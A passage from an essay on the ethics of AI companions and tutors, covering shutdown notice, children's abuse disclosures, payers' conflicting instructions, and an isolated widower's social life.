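Moxie's owners expected to have only days, too little time to prepare a child or find a lonely man a regular visitor. Six months' notice would be more reasonable. A failing company can't pay for six months of servers, so it has to save the money while it's still selling robots. If a robot cost $5 a month to run, six months would cost $30, less than 4% of Moxie's price, and the company could put that in a trust its creditors can't reach. Knox and colleagues suggest insurance or a contractual duty to release the code. China requires advance notice of a closure where possible, although Latham & Watkins mention no minimum period.

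Notice does little to help someone who has nowhere else to go. Under the APA's ethics code, psychologists should also plan for interruptions to their services and, where appropriate, suggest other providers before they end therapy. Tavory argues that developers working in mental health should have duties similar to a therapist's. For a user with no one else, that should mean finding a service that has agreed to take her, because a list of phone numbers leaves her to search when she is least able to.

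She should also be able to take her records with her. China gives users the right to copy their chat history, which lets them keep something that mattered to them. An archive can also keep people trying to bring a companion back, as happened to the user who repeatedly reloaded old conversations. The provider should therefore add a short practical summary for the next carer, listing her routines, medicine reminders and the people she talks about. She should decide what goes into it, because she may have told the system things she has told nobody else.

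Finally, a person should phone her before the service ends and again afterwards. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that China's draft rules required elderly users to name a guardian or emergency contact when they registered. Someone who is completely alone has no one to name, so the provider, or the agency that gave out the device, would have to supply a contact, such as a paid visitor or a volunteer. It should do so when the service starts, because a company that is closing down has no staff to spare.

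### When a child confides in a tutor

A child whose only teacher is a chatbot may tell it before anyone else that somebody is hurting her. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a 22-year-old man, said his mother had always been emotionally abusive and that his AI companion was the only one he could turn to. A child in his position might tell an AI maths tutor the same thing.

Government guidance in England tells school staff never to promise a child that they will keep a report of abuse secret, and to pass the report to a specially trained colleague. American states require teachers to report suspected abuse to the authorities. Software can't have that duty because it isn't a person, and employees of the company that runs it may never see the conversation. China's rules on AI companions don't solve this problem for educational services without continuing emotional interaction, because they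 exclude those services.

Products for children usually keep parents informed. *Social and Emotional Skills Training with Embodied Moxie* (2020) describes an app that gave parents figures on their child's interactions with the robot. China's rules for AI companions let parents receive safety alerts and read summaries of their child's use. This is normally sensible because a father should know that his daughter is miserable about her exams. But if he is hurting her, the alert tells him that she has talked, and he may punish her or take the phone away.

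An AI tutor should tell a child at the start, in words she understands, that it can't keep a secret if someone is hurting her. If she tells it anyway, it should thank her, say that it isn't her fault and ask only what it needs to find out whether she is safe now. It should avoid leading questions, which could distort her account. It should then pass her exact words to a trained person and leave them out of any summary her parents can read.

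A trained person needs to review the system's alerts because many will be wrong. Suppose a service has 100,000 pupils, of whom 1,000 are being abused. The system correctly flags 900 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,000, or 1,980 pupils. Fewer than a third of its 2,880 alerts are then correct. If it reported every alert to the authorities, nearly 2,000 families could wrongly face an investigation. Reviewing each alert for 20 minutes would take 960 hours, about half a year's full-time work for one person, which is a modest amount for a service of that size.

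The reviewer should call the emergency services if the child is in immediate danger, and otherwise the local child protection service. Where there isn't one, the best contact might be a health worker, a child helpline or an aunt the child trusts. If the child is distressed but there is no sign of abuse, the tutor can usually ask her which adult she would like to tell. A provider that can't supply a reviewer may still be able to teach fractions safely, but it shouldn't give children a tutor that invites them to confide in it.

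### When someone else pays

Adults also need protection from whoever pays for the system. A health insurer might want an AI companion to talk a woman out of going to hospital. A care home might want it to stop residents from pressing the call bell, and a son might want it to tell him whether his father is drinking. Each could say this is for the person's own good, and sometimes that would be true.

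The payer can reasonably decide which service to buy and what it should cover. But an adult user should decide what the system says to him and what it reports about him. Anthropic's constitution similarly lets a business restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against their basic interests. The companion can tell the woman that her symptom can wait until morning if that's true, but it shouldn't play down a danger to save the insurer money. It should ask the father before it tells his son anything. China's rules likewise forbid providers to share conversations with third parties without the user's explicit consent, unless the law provides otherwise.

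There are exceptions when someone's life is in danger or when they can no longer make the decision themselves. A proxy may then have to decide, guided by what the person would have wanted. But people rarely lose the ability to make every decision at once. A man who can't manage his savings may still know that he doesn't want his daughter to read his conversations. A clinician should judge whether he can decide, because the payer has an interest in the answer. One test for any instruction is whether the payer would let the beneficiary hear it. If a care home tells the companion to discourage residents from using the call bell, and wouldn't want them to know, the companion shouldn't follow that instruction.

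### A man who stops seeing his neighbour

Suppose a widower of 84 talks every day to an AI companion that his county pays for. His neighbour used to come for coffee on Tuesdays, but he has put her off three weeks running. He tells the companion this and says it's easier company than she is.

If a man is avoiding a visitor, his AI companion shouldn't assume that it is the cause. He might have trouble hearing her, be embarrassed about the state of the kitchen, or be depressed. She might also keep asking him for money, in which case he is right to avoid her. The companion should ask him what the visits have been like lately.

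If a man says that visits tire him out, his AI companion can help make them easier. It could suggest that the woman who comes on Tuesdays stay for half an hour instead of a whole afternoon, offer to help him phone her, and stay quiet while she's there. It can also tell him truthfully that it can talk with him but can't bring him soup or see that he has lost weight. It shouldn't tell him that he will always have it, because the county may stop paying for it.

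The companion should raise the subject of his social life once, accept a refusal and ask again in a few weeks, as a good friend probably would. Some people would object that a machine has no business managing his social life, and they would have a point if it raised the subject every day. If he refuses, it should stay just as friendly, and it shouldn't report him to his neighbour or the county for preferring to be alone. If he has also stopped eating, or seems confused in a way he wasn't last month, it should tell him it's worried and ask to call the person he named when he got the device. If he is in serious danger, it should call even if he objects.

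The county could unintentionally make the problem worse if it judges the programme by how much people use it. If his conversations grow from 40 minutes a day to 70 after the visits stop, his record will look like a success. The county should also ask him every few months whom he has seen. If he says that he always found the neighbour tiresome and doesn't miss her, the companion could help him look for someone he likes better.
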